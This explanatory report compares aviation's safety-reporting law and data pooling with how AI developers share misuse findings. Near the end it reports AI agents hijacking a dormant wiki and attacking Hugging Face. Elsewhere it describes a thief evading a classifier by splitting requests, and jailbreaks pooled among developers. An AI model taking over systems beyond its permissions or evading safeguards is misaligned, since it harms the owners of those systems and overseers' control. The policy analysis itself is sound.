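*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify misuse. It models nine kinds of cyber attack and estimates the yearly damage from each using four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

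In an invented example, 200 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes a loss of $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If an abuse team finds that AI now lets each attacker make fifty attempts, the estimate rises to $100 million. The finding changes one factor, and anyone who disagrees with the estimate can say which number they dispute.

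The researchers set a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked how each factor would change as AI systems scored better on two tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A computer simulation drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total damage instead of a single figure.

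In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. No single factor explained the increase. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted smaller effects than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, which seems right. Their models also depend on a fixed relation between test scores and harm, so somebody would have to revise the estimates whenever attackers changed their targets in response to a new safeguard.

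The best argument for such models is that their predictions can be proved wrong, which is a considerable advantage in an assurance loop. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures don't change, the developer has a clear reason to review the model. A prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Murray and colleagues also describe less demanding approaches. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a matrix with ten levels, each covering a range of probabilities or harms, so that severity extends from marginal to globally catastrophic. To estimate probability, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. This would have avoided the 2A result, because the assessor must consider each step even when there is no precedent. Rodriguez and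 colleagues examined more than 12,000 real incidents of AI-assisted cyber attack, identified the steps that take most of an attacker's resources, and asked how much AI reduces the resources needed. This method makes good use of misuse findings, since an abuse team can often see which step a user needed help with.

### Which method for which finding?

A developer does not have to choose one method for everything. The sensible choice depends mostly on what the finding contains.

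| Finding | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar fraud, one of hundreds | Matrix | Quick, and sends the case to the right person |
| A serious attempt that failed | Barrier score | Shows how close it came, whatever the outcome |
| A new kind of attacker, or a new way past a safeguard | Threat, vulnerability and consequence | Shows which part of the register is wrong |
| A steady rise in a common type of attack | Quantitative model | Data on attempts and losses exist to test it |
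| Signs that a model could enable an unprecedented catastrophe | Step-by-step scenario with ranges | Does not need a precedent |

The numbers in the last row will be the least certain, and their ranges may be too wide to support a decision. If so, the developer can follow Brown and Cox and choose the safeguards that limit the worst plausible loss. It can also repair its matrix easily, by deleting the historical descriptions for severity A and requiring the chief executive to sign off every case at that level, however improbable. The chief executive would then see many more cases, most of which would never lead to harm.

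## What legal protection do safety reports and reporters get?

The first officer who reported the late descent at the coastal airport took a risk, because her report showed that she and her captain had landed when the airline's rule required them to go around. If the airline had punished her, the next pilot would probably have kept quiet.

Aviation's approach to this problem is called **just culture**. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A captain who misjudges a steep descent on an unfamiliar route is therefore unlikely to be punished, but reporting a flight flown drunk would not protect the captain. Most of the difficulty is in settling who classifies each case and what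 they may read before deciding.

### The protection in Annex 19

Appendix 3 of Annex 19 sets the international rules. Under the text ICAO adopted in 2025, States "shall" protect voluntary reports and the people and organisations behind them. For mandatory reports, ICAO only recommends the same protection. The distinction makes some sense, because voluntary reports depend on people's willingness to write them. The law can require people to file mandatory reports, but it can't easily make them report frankly.

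States must ensure that nobody uses protected data or information for:

- disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel or organisations;
- disclosure to the public;
- any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety.

A State may still act on a report by taking any preventive, corrective or remedial action that safety requires. For example, an authority could change an arrival route because of the first officer's report, but it could not fine her based on it.

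Appendix 3 allows three exceptions. A "competent authority" may lift the protection if it determines that:

- **Misconduct:** facts and circumstances reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity may have caused the occurrence.
- **Justice:** the proper administration of justice requires the release, and its benefits outweigh the harm it is likely to do to future reporting.
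- **Safety:** maintaining or improving safety requires the release, and its benefits outweigh the same harm.

Before applying the justice or safety exception, the authority must review the material and weigh the effect on future reporting at home and abroad. The misconduct exception requires neither step. It also covers criminal activity, which ICAO added fairly recently, in Amendment 1. The guidance that preceded Appendix 3 referred to intent, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. In a country where carelessness that causes a death is a crime, the misconduct exception could cover many honest mistakes.

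Each State chooses its competent authority, which may be a court or an aviation body, and may choose different authorities for different circumstances. The authority considers whether the source consents. A judge and a safety regulator could easily weigh the same report differently, so ICAO recommends that aviation and justice authorities agree in advance on how to handle such cases.

Even when an exception applies, the State must provide safeguards for material used in proceedings. ICAO's examples are protective orders, closed hearings, private review by a judge, and removal of names. States with right-to-know laws, such as freedom-of-information acts, must exempt voluntarily supplied safety information from those laws. Each State must also designate a custodian, a person or organisation that applies these protections to its safety data.

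Cockpit voice recordings get similar protection because few other professions have to work with a microphone running. Once an official accident or incident investigation opens, the rules on investigations protect its records instead.

Appendix 3 leaves States free to write their own laws, so the first officer's protection depends on where she works. The SMS framework also requires her airline's safety policy to state which behaviour is unacceptable and when disciplinary action will not apply. She should have been able to look this up in that policy before she filed.

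### The American version

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It explained in an early circular that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement, and that those who did report had not always given meaningful information. That August, the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which does not penalise pilots.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works. The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable strip. NASA screens each report. It sends reports about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and leaves the names in both. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps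 no copy. It also removes anything else that might identify the people involved. NASA staffs the system with active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics, and does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline.

The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them for enforcement, apart from those on crimes and accidents. But it may learn of the same event in another way, for instance from a controller. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if:

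1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
3. the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
4. the pilot proves that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

Even with the waiver, the finding of a violation goes on the pilot's record, according to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

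It also does not bind employers. Many American airline employees report instead through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which their employer runs under an agreement with the FAA. AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023) counts more than 900 agreements and over 100,000 reports a year. Under the statutory text in the FAA's *AC 120 66C Appendix B*, a report loses both the enforcement incentive and the protection from disclosure if the programme rejects it. A law firm's commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights concludes that employers can still discipline a reporter under their own policies unless the report was the only source of the information.

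A separate rule, Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, protects information that companies voluntarily give the government. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) explains that the agency needed the rule because airlines would let its staff look at their analyses of flight-recorder data but not take them away. The airlines feared that once the FAA had the data, it might have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act.

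Under Part 193 the FAA can issue an order that protects a whole class of information. The current text, in eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*, requires it to find that:

- companies or individuals provide the information voluntarily;
- the information concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
- receiving it helps the FAA do its job;
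- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's responsibilities.

According to FAA slides, the agency has issued such orders for ASAP reports, flight data, companies' voluntary disclosures and air traffic reports. The FAA may still publish summaries without names to explain a new rule. It may also disclose information for a criminal investigation, to warn of threats to aviation, or to correct a dangerous condition that "continues uncorrected". Part 193 does not cover penalties, so an airline may have the FAA's promise of secrecy but not of leniency, unless another policy provides it.

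### A court tests the protection

On 27 August 2006, Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In the litigation that followed, *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky*, the victims' families asked Comair for reports its pilots had filed under its ASAP. Comair refused and argued that the reports were privileged, meaning a court could not compel their release.

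In 2008 the federal court ruled against Comair and declined to create a new privilege, because Congress had restricted disclosure by the FAA and other agencies but not by airlines. Part 193 likewise covers only what the FAA receives under a protected programme, not the airline's own copy. In 1997, however, a federal court in Florida had recognised a qualified privilege for similar reports in a case over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia.

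Pilots who filed reports with Comair had probably assumed the reports would stay confidential. The families had the better legal argument for seeing the reports, and a good moral one, since the reports might have shown what the airline already knew. An AI developer should therefore find out whether a court would honour a promise of confidentiality before making it to staff.

### The European version

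Articles 15 and 16 of the European Union's regulation give reporters more protection against employers, and cover both mandatory and voluntary reports. Nobody may use information on occurrences to attribute blame or liability. National databases may not include names. Within a company, only designated staff may see names, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary.

An employer may not treat employees or contractors worse because of information a reporter supplied. This rule also protects people mentioned in the report, so it would cover the captain as well as the first officer. Authorities must not start proceedings over an unintended breach they know about only from a report. If they start disciplinary or administrative proceedings anyway, they can't use the report against either pilot. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a serious disregard of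 an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

Article 16 protects people who report. The coastal airline learned of most of the other approaches from flight data, and the article does not prevent it from using that data to discipline the crews who flew them, though other rules or a union agreement might.

Each company must write internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Each country must designate a body that employees can complain to if their employer breaks the rules. The United Kingdom has kept the article in its own law, and *Protection of the information source* describes the Civil Aviation Authority as reviewing companies' rules.

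| What the reporter may fear | NASA's reporting system | Part 193 | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty from the authority | Waived on four conditions | Not covered | Barred for unintended breaches known only from the report |
| Discipline by the employer | Not covered | Not covered | Barred, except for serious misconduct |
| Public release | NASA removes identities | FAA withholds, with exceptions | Confidential, with names kept out of databases |
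| A victim's lawsuit | Not covered | FAA can resist a subpoena but must obey a court order | Left to national law |

All of the European protections leave national criminal law intact. A prosecutor may therefore be able to do what an employer may not.

### Who needs protection when someone misuses an AI system?

Unlike the first officer, the payroll thief meant to do harm and reported nothing, so just culture does not protect him. A developer can ban him and, subject to privacy law, pass his details to the police without discouraging future reporters.

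The person who needs protection works for the developer. Suppose an engineer raised the classifier's threshold because it was blocking too many legitimate administrators, and a month later the change let the thief through. She is probably the only person who can explain the failure quickly. If she expects to lose her job for it, she may wait to see whether anyone else works it out. The developer faces the same choice when deciding how much to tell a regulator or competitors.

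Appendix 3 would protect the engineer poorly if a legislature copied it unchanged. Its misconduct exception applies when criminal activity may have caused the occurrence, and crime causes many cases of AI misuse. The thief's crime would be enough to remove protection from the engineer's explanation. This matters less in aviation, where the person who reports an error is often the person who made it, so evidence of a crime usually counts against someone who was relying on the protection. For AI, the exception should depend on the conduct of the person or company that wants protection. The engineer would lose protection if she had taken a bribe to weaken the classifier, but not because a stranger exploited her mistake.

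It would also help to treat the parts of a misuse record differently:

| Part of the record | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| The customer's identity, requests and the model's answers | Available to police and courts under ordinary law |
| An employee's account of why a safeguard failed | No discipline for honest mistakes; release only after a review like the one for Annex 19's justice exception |
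| What managers knew before release, and what they decided | No special protection |
| Details that would help the next attacker | Open to regulators, closed to the public |

People would argue over the boundary between the second and third rows. If the engineer warned her manager in March and the theft happened in May, her warning is both a candid report and evidence of what the manager knew. The sensible rule would protect her from punishment and let the victims use the warning against the company.

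People who assess risks also need some protection from being judged in hindsight. The European regulation's preamble asks States not to prosecute an authority's analysts for decisions that later prove wrong but were proportionate given the information available at the time. This covers only public officials, but the same protection would equally suit the employee who wrote "small-time fraudster" in the threat model.

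American law already gives developers some of the protection they need. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent or that the earlier product was defective. A developer can therefore strengthen its classifier after the theft without giving plaintiffs that proof. But the rule doesn't necessarily protect the analysis that led to the improvement. A cautious company may have its lawyers direct that analysis so that attorney-client privilege applies, and the people who maintain the risk register may then never read it.

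### Whistleblower law for AI staff

Whistleblower law covers a different situation, where an employee believes the company is doing something dangerous or illegal and won't stop. In 2001, the FAA responded to commenters who complained that Part 193 did not protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It said this was beyond the rule's scope and pointed to another statute, which protects airline employees who tell the government about safety violations.

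AI employees had little protection designed for them until recently. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 partly answers them. It prohibits developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees who reasonably believe that:

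- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; or
- the developer has violated SB 53 itself.

The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the reporter monthly updates. These updates are useful for the same reason that ICAO wants the safety manager to reply to the first officer.

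The law also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a customer-support worker who notices the payroll thefts is probably not covered. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The engineer's threshold did not contribute to harm on that scale, and a poor setting is not in itself a violation. California's general whistleblower law sets no minimum level of harm, but it requires a suspected breach of some law, so it would not help the engineer either.

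The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers many areas of EU law and cites the aviation regulation as an earlier example. Its preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, says that businesses are the primary source of evidence about unsafe products and that insiders are much the closest to that evidence. The same is true of AI misuse, where the developer holds the logs. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of that Act, so protection for a European employee also depends on having a breach to report.

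These laws therefore help employees who want to expose a company much more than those who want to admit an error to a colleague. An assurance loop depends mainly on admissions of error, because there should be many more of them. A developer could adopt the European rule on employers as its own policy without waiting for legislation.

### What does confidentiality cost the public?

The FAA received about 34 comments on its proposed Part 193, including some from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *USA Today*. Critics wrote that the public needed to see how the agency handled safety problems, that industry could use the rule to hide them, and that it was paternalistic to withhold information because people might misinterpret it.

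The FAA accepted that the public had a strong interest in disclosure. Its main answer, which Congress had also given, was that the public would lose nothing, because airlines were not handing over this information anyway. When some commenters asked the FAA to make reporting compulsory, it replied that companies required to report tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more". It also considered anonymous reports a poor substitute, because it could not question the reporter or require them to correct the problem.

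This argument is fairly strong for aviation, but it depends on how people would behave without protection, which is hard to measure. The hundred thousand ASAP reports filed each year show that people will report under a protected system, but not how many would have reported without one.

The argument is weaker for AI. Developers already publish some of their misuse findings, so a broad promise of secrecy could reduce what the public sees. Victims of a major air accident can usually read an official investigator's report even if the airline's internal reports stay confidential, but no comparable public body routinely investigates AI misuse. The small firms that lost their payrolls might never learn that an AI model was involved unless the developer told them, and they could hardly sue over a safeguard they didn't know about.

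Courts can reduce this problem by limiting what must be disclosed. In the copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A court in a misuse case could likewise give victims the facts while withholding other customers' names. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' disclosures from California's public records law, but requires the state to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

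Aviation limits secrecy in two ways that are better than a general public-interest test. First, NASA's confidentiality does not cover accidents, so it is strongest where nobody has yet suffered serious harm. AI law could likewise protect reports of attempts and near misses more than reports of completed thefts. Second, the FAA may disclose protected information if the danger it describes has not been corrected. Under a similar rule, the developer could keep the engineer's report confidential while it repaired the classifier, but a regulator could publish the problem if the company did not change the threshold.

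## How do competing companies pool safety data?

The coastal airline took a summer to discover that a new arrival route brought its aircraft in too high. Other airlines flew the same route, and the smaller ones could easily have missed the problem. Suppose eight of them each make about 50 landings a month at the airport, normally including one unstable approach. After the route changes, four of them have two and the other four have three. An airline that averages one a month will have three or more by chance about one month in twelve, so none of the eight has much reason to investigate. But their combined count has risen from 8 to 20, and a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 months.

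Only someone with all eight airlines' data can notice this. NBAA, the American business aviation association, makes the same argument to its members, many of whom fly too little to judge their risks from their own data.

### How CAST turns accidents into fixes

Two American airliner crashes in May and July 1996 killed 340 people. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes the commissions and industry groups that followed. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) formed that year to pursue it. According to slides published by ICAO, its members include airline associations, Airbus, Boeing, pilots' unions, the FAA and NASA. They decide by consensus, and their commitments are voluntary.

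One of the first problems they took on was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without knowing how close it is. ALPA's *Safer Skies*, an article from the largest American pilots' union, mentions the two kinds of team that handled such problems. The work went roughly like this:

1. A joint safety analysis team went through past accidents, wrote down what had gone wrong at each point and proposed interventions that might have broken the chain.
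2. The team scored each intervention on how far it would have prevented the accident, how confident the team was that it would work, and how often the same problem was likely to come up in future.
3. A joint safety implementation team took the high scorers, asked which were feasible and drew up plans for them.
4. CAST adopted the plans it agreed on as "safety enhancements". The first on its list was a warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and alerts the crew.
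5. Analysts now check whether enhancements work, using flight data from many airlines. For terrain, they can count how often the warning sounds, and where. A cluster of alerts over one hill may mean that the usual route passes too close to it.

The scores in the second step are expert judgements and can be wrong, but the fifth step gives people a chance to discover the errors. The fourth step was not entirely voluntary, because in 2000 the FAA made the warning system compulsory and gave airlines until 2005 to fit it to their existing aircraft.

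### Did CAST cut the risk by 83 per cent?

FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* states that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008 "as a result" of CAST's safety enhancements. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* also credits the enhancements, but dates the achievement to 2007. MITRE (2021), the non-profit organisation that analyses the industry's pooled data, makes a weaker claim, that programmes like CAST "contributed to" the fall, alongside better aircraft, air traffic management and regulation. The FAA has also made the weaker claim, in a press release carried by AviationPros that credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

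The weak claim is much easier to defend. CAST worked through the whole industry, so there is no comparable group of American airlines that operated without it. Fatal accidents were already rare, so one crash more or less can shift the percentage a good deal. Even for the terrain warning, it is hard to divide the credit between the people who invented the device, the team that recommended it and the regulator that required it. The original goal and the 83 per cent figure also use different measures. The goal concerned the rate of fatal accidents, in which a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills two hundred, while the 83 per cent refers to fatality risk.

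CAST very probably saved lives, but nobody can say how much of the 83 per cent is due to it. Its next goal was to halve the fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. The collision near Washington happened in the last year of that period. The older teams have since moved into a new structure, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### ASIAS and the trusted third party

As accidents became rarer, CAST needed evidence other than accidents. In October 2007, according to ASIAS's *About: History*, the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). ASIAS draws on flight-recorder data, reports from flight crews and maintenance staff, and data from air traffic controllers. The American road-safety agency, NHTSA (2016), reports that by April 2016, 45 airlines took part and the programme could use data from operators responsible for 99 per cent of American commercial airline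 operations. Mark's later *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* lists 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities.

An airline may hesitate to join the programme because its rivals or its regulator might learn about its bad landings. MITRE, which analyses the data, runs research centres for the federal government and is neither a rival nor a regulator, so airlines and the regulator already had some reason to trust it. According to NBAA, the programme gathers data from participants, removes whatever identifies them and then combines the data. The FAA funds the programme, so MITRE is not fully independent. But MITRE has its own reason to keep the data confidential, because a single leak could drive the airlines away and leave it with nothing to analyse.

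MITRE's analysts also cannot look into whatever they like. An executive board with members from government and industry has to authorise the work, which is of four kinds:

- **Directed studies** examine one question in depth, such as why approaches to a particular airport are unstable.
- **Assessments of safety enhancements** check whether a fix has had its intended effect.
- **Known-risk monitoring** tracks dangers that everybody already recognises.
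- **Vulnerability discovery** looks for dangers that nobody has named yet.

Participants can also compare their own rates with the combined rate, which is called benchmarking. In May the coastal airline had 70 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings at the airport. If the other airlines' rate there had also jumped to about 70, the cause was probably the route or the weather. If their rate had stayed at 20, the airline should have looked at its own crews first. This comparison would have saved the investigating captain many interviews, but no airline can make it using only its own flight data.

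Participants withhold the crew's identity and, from other airlines, the identity of the airline. Because the pool receives reports without names, an analyst who finds the first officer's report there cannot call her to ask what the controllers said. NASA's staff, by contrast, can question a reporter before they return the identity strip.

The results do reach individual airlines. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* reported 19 safety enhancements drawn from the data, and the FAA expects airlines to assess the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, even if they decline to contribute data. Inspectors check that an airline has considered these risks in its SMS, and an airline that has not may get more surveillance.

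### Data4Safety, Europe's later start

EASA's equivalent, Data4Safety, has taken much longer to build. According to EASA, it began with a feasibility study in 2015, moved to a proof of concept in 2017 and put its data platforms into service in mid-2024. EASA planned to reach the operational phase in 2026. The first wave of expansion brought in 13 national authorities, 8 operators and 9 air navigation service providers, according to *Annual report 2023*, which calls this a significant portion of the EU's commercial airline fleet. That count is now three years old, so it is a poor guide to the programme's present size, and it doesn't show how many flights the data cover.

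EASA's *2024 – An exciting year ahead for Data4Safety* promised members dashboards of safety indicators and "blind" benchmarking, which lets a member compare itself with others without learning who they are. It also announced the first two directed studies of this phase. One was about crews who set their altimeters to the wrong air pressure, so that the aircraft is lower than they think, and the other was about take-offs with too little performance. Members were to receive the results during 2024.

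EASA reports that its experts ran the first use cases on the new platforms later that year and that members saw live demonstrations. This is evidence that the platforms work, but it doesn't yet show that any airline flies more safely because of them. After nine years of preparation, it is reasonable to want that evidence.

### What AI developers share with each other

The closest AI counterpart is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. It covers three categories, as set out in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

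- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, including safeguards, model evaluations and profiles of threat actors. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the information goes to teams that can act on it.

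The pool's narrow scope leaves gaps. The payroll thief exploited a flaw by splitting up his requests, so his method belongs in the pool. It is less clear whether the network of fake dating profiles does, because its operators may not have bypassed any safeguards and the Forum's examples of large-scale harm don't include fraud, even on that scale.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" biology and cyber security prompts, which can serve good or bad ends. In May it wrote that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any. I would not expect it to publish a jailbreak, but it could say how many safeguards members changed,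 or how quickly.

| | CAST | ASIAS | Data4Safety | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Accident findings, later also pooled data | Flight data, staff reports, controllers' data | Safety data from European members | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Who may see it | Member organisations | MITRE's analysts; participants see combined results | Members, without each other's names | Member companies |
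| How people analyse it | Joint teams score possible fixes | Studies authorised by a joint board | Dashboards, benchmarking, directed studies | Mostly in each company's own safety teams |
| What comes out | Safety enhancements | Trends, benchmarks, checks on enhancements | Benchmarks and study results | Guidance, test data, changes inside companies |

The Forum's members exchange individual findings, while ASIAS also produces rates. A developer that receives a jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day, while an airline can't act that directly on a trend line. But without rates, the developer can't tell whether a payroll thief it finds is one of three in the industry or one of three thousand.

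Companies also exchange information in pairs, as when a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the scam operation in Cambodia. They seem to share most readily when they are the victims. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models. They have an obvious commercial reason to do so, but less reason to warn one another about a man who robs small firms.

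### Is there a government centre or a neutral analyst?

Many developers also have voluntary channels to the American government, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's director gave to a congressional subcommittee in June. One runs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. The advice is reasonable, though the Forum he directs is itself an existing channel.

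CAISI already evaluates models, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports worries in the industry that it lacks the expertise and money for increasingly complex systems. Evaluating models is also different work from pooling misuse findings. Private conversations between CAISI and each company would pool those findings only if CAISI staff are allowed to combine them and send the result back to all the companies.

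Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the labs first wanted federal oversight and now model the body on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American brokers.

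*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation* (Li, 2026, Wallstreetcn) relays plans for the body to set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and support outside testing before release. Its founders have not settled how it would divide the work with CAISI, and they don't expect Meta or many developers of open models to join in the first round. An incident-reporting rule could supply data for a pool, but the pool would still need an analyst whom competitors trust.

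Two of MITRE's other projects suggest how to arrange that. In 2012 the American health department launched a partnership against healthcare fraud, modelled on ASIAS. According to MITRE, insurers, government agencies and law enforcement give their data to a trusted third party. This is a better precedent for handling AI misuse than anything in aviation, because fraudsters act on purpose and can move from one insurer to the next. In a demonstration project for the Asia-Pacific region, MITRE analysed the data while the Flight Safety Foundation, an advocacy organisation, designed the rules for sharing them. AI developers could divide the work in the same way, so that the organisation holding the data does not also set the rules for using them.

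### Do aviation's lessons carry over?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry consortia have been key to safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in frontier AI too. One reason it gives is that consortia can use the companies' own expertise and resources. It draws eight lessons, four of them from aviation, and makes five recommendations to consortia such as the Forum and two to national regulators.

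The aviation record supports the argument about industry expertise. Pilots and manufacturers understood why crews flew into hills, and a regulator working alone would have taken longer to find out. The Forum similarly brings together the people who build safeguards, and its account of the first year, though thin, also suggests that their expertise helps.

The record gives less support to relying on voluntary action. The FAA was a member of CAST from the start. It could turn a recommendation into a rule, as it did with terrain warnings, and its inspectors still ask airlines what they have done about pooled findings. The Forum has no regulator in that role. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that voluntary governance of this kind produces "a floor that binds only the signatories". Even signatories may not want to do more than that minimum. Meta belongs to the Forum, but ETV Bharat reports that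 Meta's chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

CAST also had a measurable public target. The Forum has set no comparable goal for misuse, and doing so would be difficult because its members have no agreed measure of how much misuse there is. Simpson and colleagues are probably right that consortia can help, but aviation's consortium worked alongside a regulator and was accountable for meeting a numerical target.

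### Competition law in a small industry

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, because exchanging plans or prices can easily lead to an agreement not to compete. Airlines can share flight-recorder data while revealing little about future fares, but AI safety information reveals more about the product itself. For example, a warning that a new model is dangerously good at hacking also shows competitors how capable it is. If several developers agreed to hold back their models until all had a certain safeguard, a regulator might see that as an agreement to restrict supply.

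The Frontier Model Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the scope of its agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The list of permitted uses also helps define that scope. But in June 2026, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. Fear of such disclosure led the FAA to write Part 193.

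Aggregation is the usual remedy, but it works badly with few participants. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies described conditions under which health-care providers could safely exchange price and cost data. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none contributing more than a quarter of the total. These conditions never applied to misuse counts, which are not prices, but they show what is needed to hide a contributor's data. ASIAS has dozens of airlines, while the Forum has six members. If only three of them published a joint total, each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

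### Names, definitions and working attacks

Airlines can remove pilots' names from pooled safety data because the lesson is usually about the route or the procedure. When AI developers share findings about misuse, the person's identity is often the most useful part. The other American company whose model Zhipu's staff turned to, for example, would have wanted to know who they were. But account names, payment details and conversations are personal data, and some suspects are innocent. A mistaken ban does more harm if every developer copies it, because it could cut somebody off from a tool they need for work. It seems sensible to share methods readily, but to share identities only after a human investigation and with some way to appeal.

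Differing definitions also make it hard to pool data. MITRE's analysts work from flight-recorder data, so they can apply one definition of an unstable approach to every airline. AI developers mostly exchange conclusions instead. Anthropic counts banned accounts, while OpenAI describes operations, each of which may involve many accounts, so nobody can add the two together. The Frontier Model Forum calls the field's taxonomies "emerging and evolving". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation's exchange of occurrence information as a useful but imperfect model, and says people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

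How an incident is defined can also determine whether outsiders learn of it. Reuters reported that OpenAI knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell below the state's reporting threshold. Both events involved AI agents rather than customers, but companies pooling data on misuse would also have to decide which events count as incidents.

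The Forum wants companies to share minor events and near misses voluntarily and to file formal reports only for serious incidents. It warns that companies will share less if joining a forum exposes them to reporting duties. That is probably true, but it is also a convenient position for companies that would prefer fewer duties. GovAI complains that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry.

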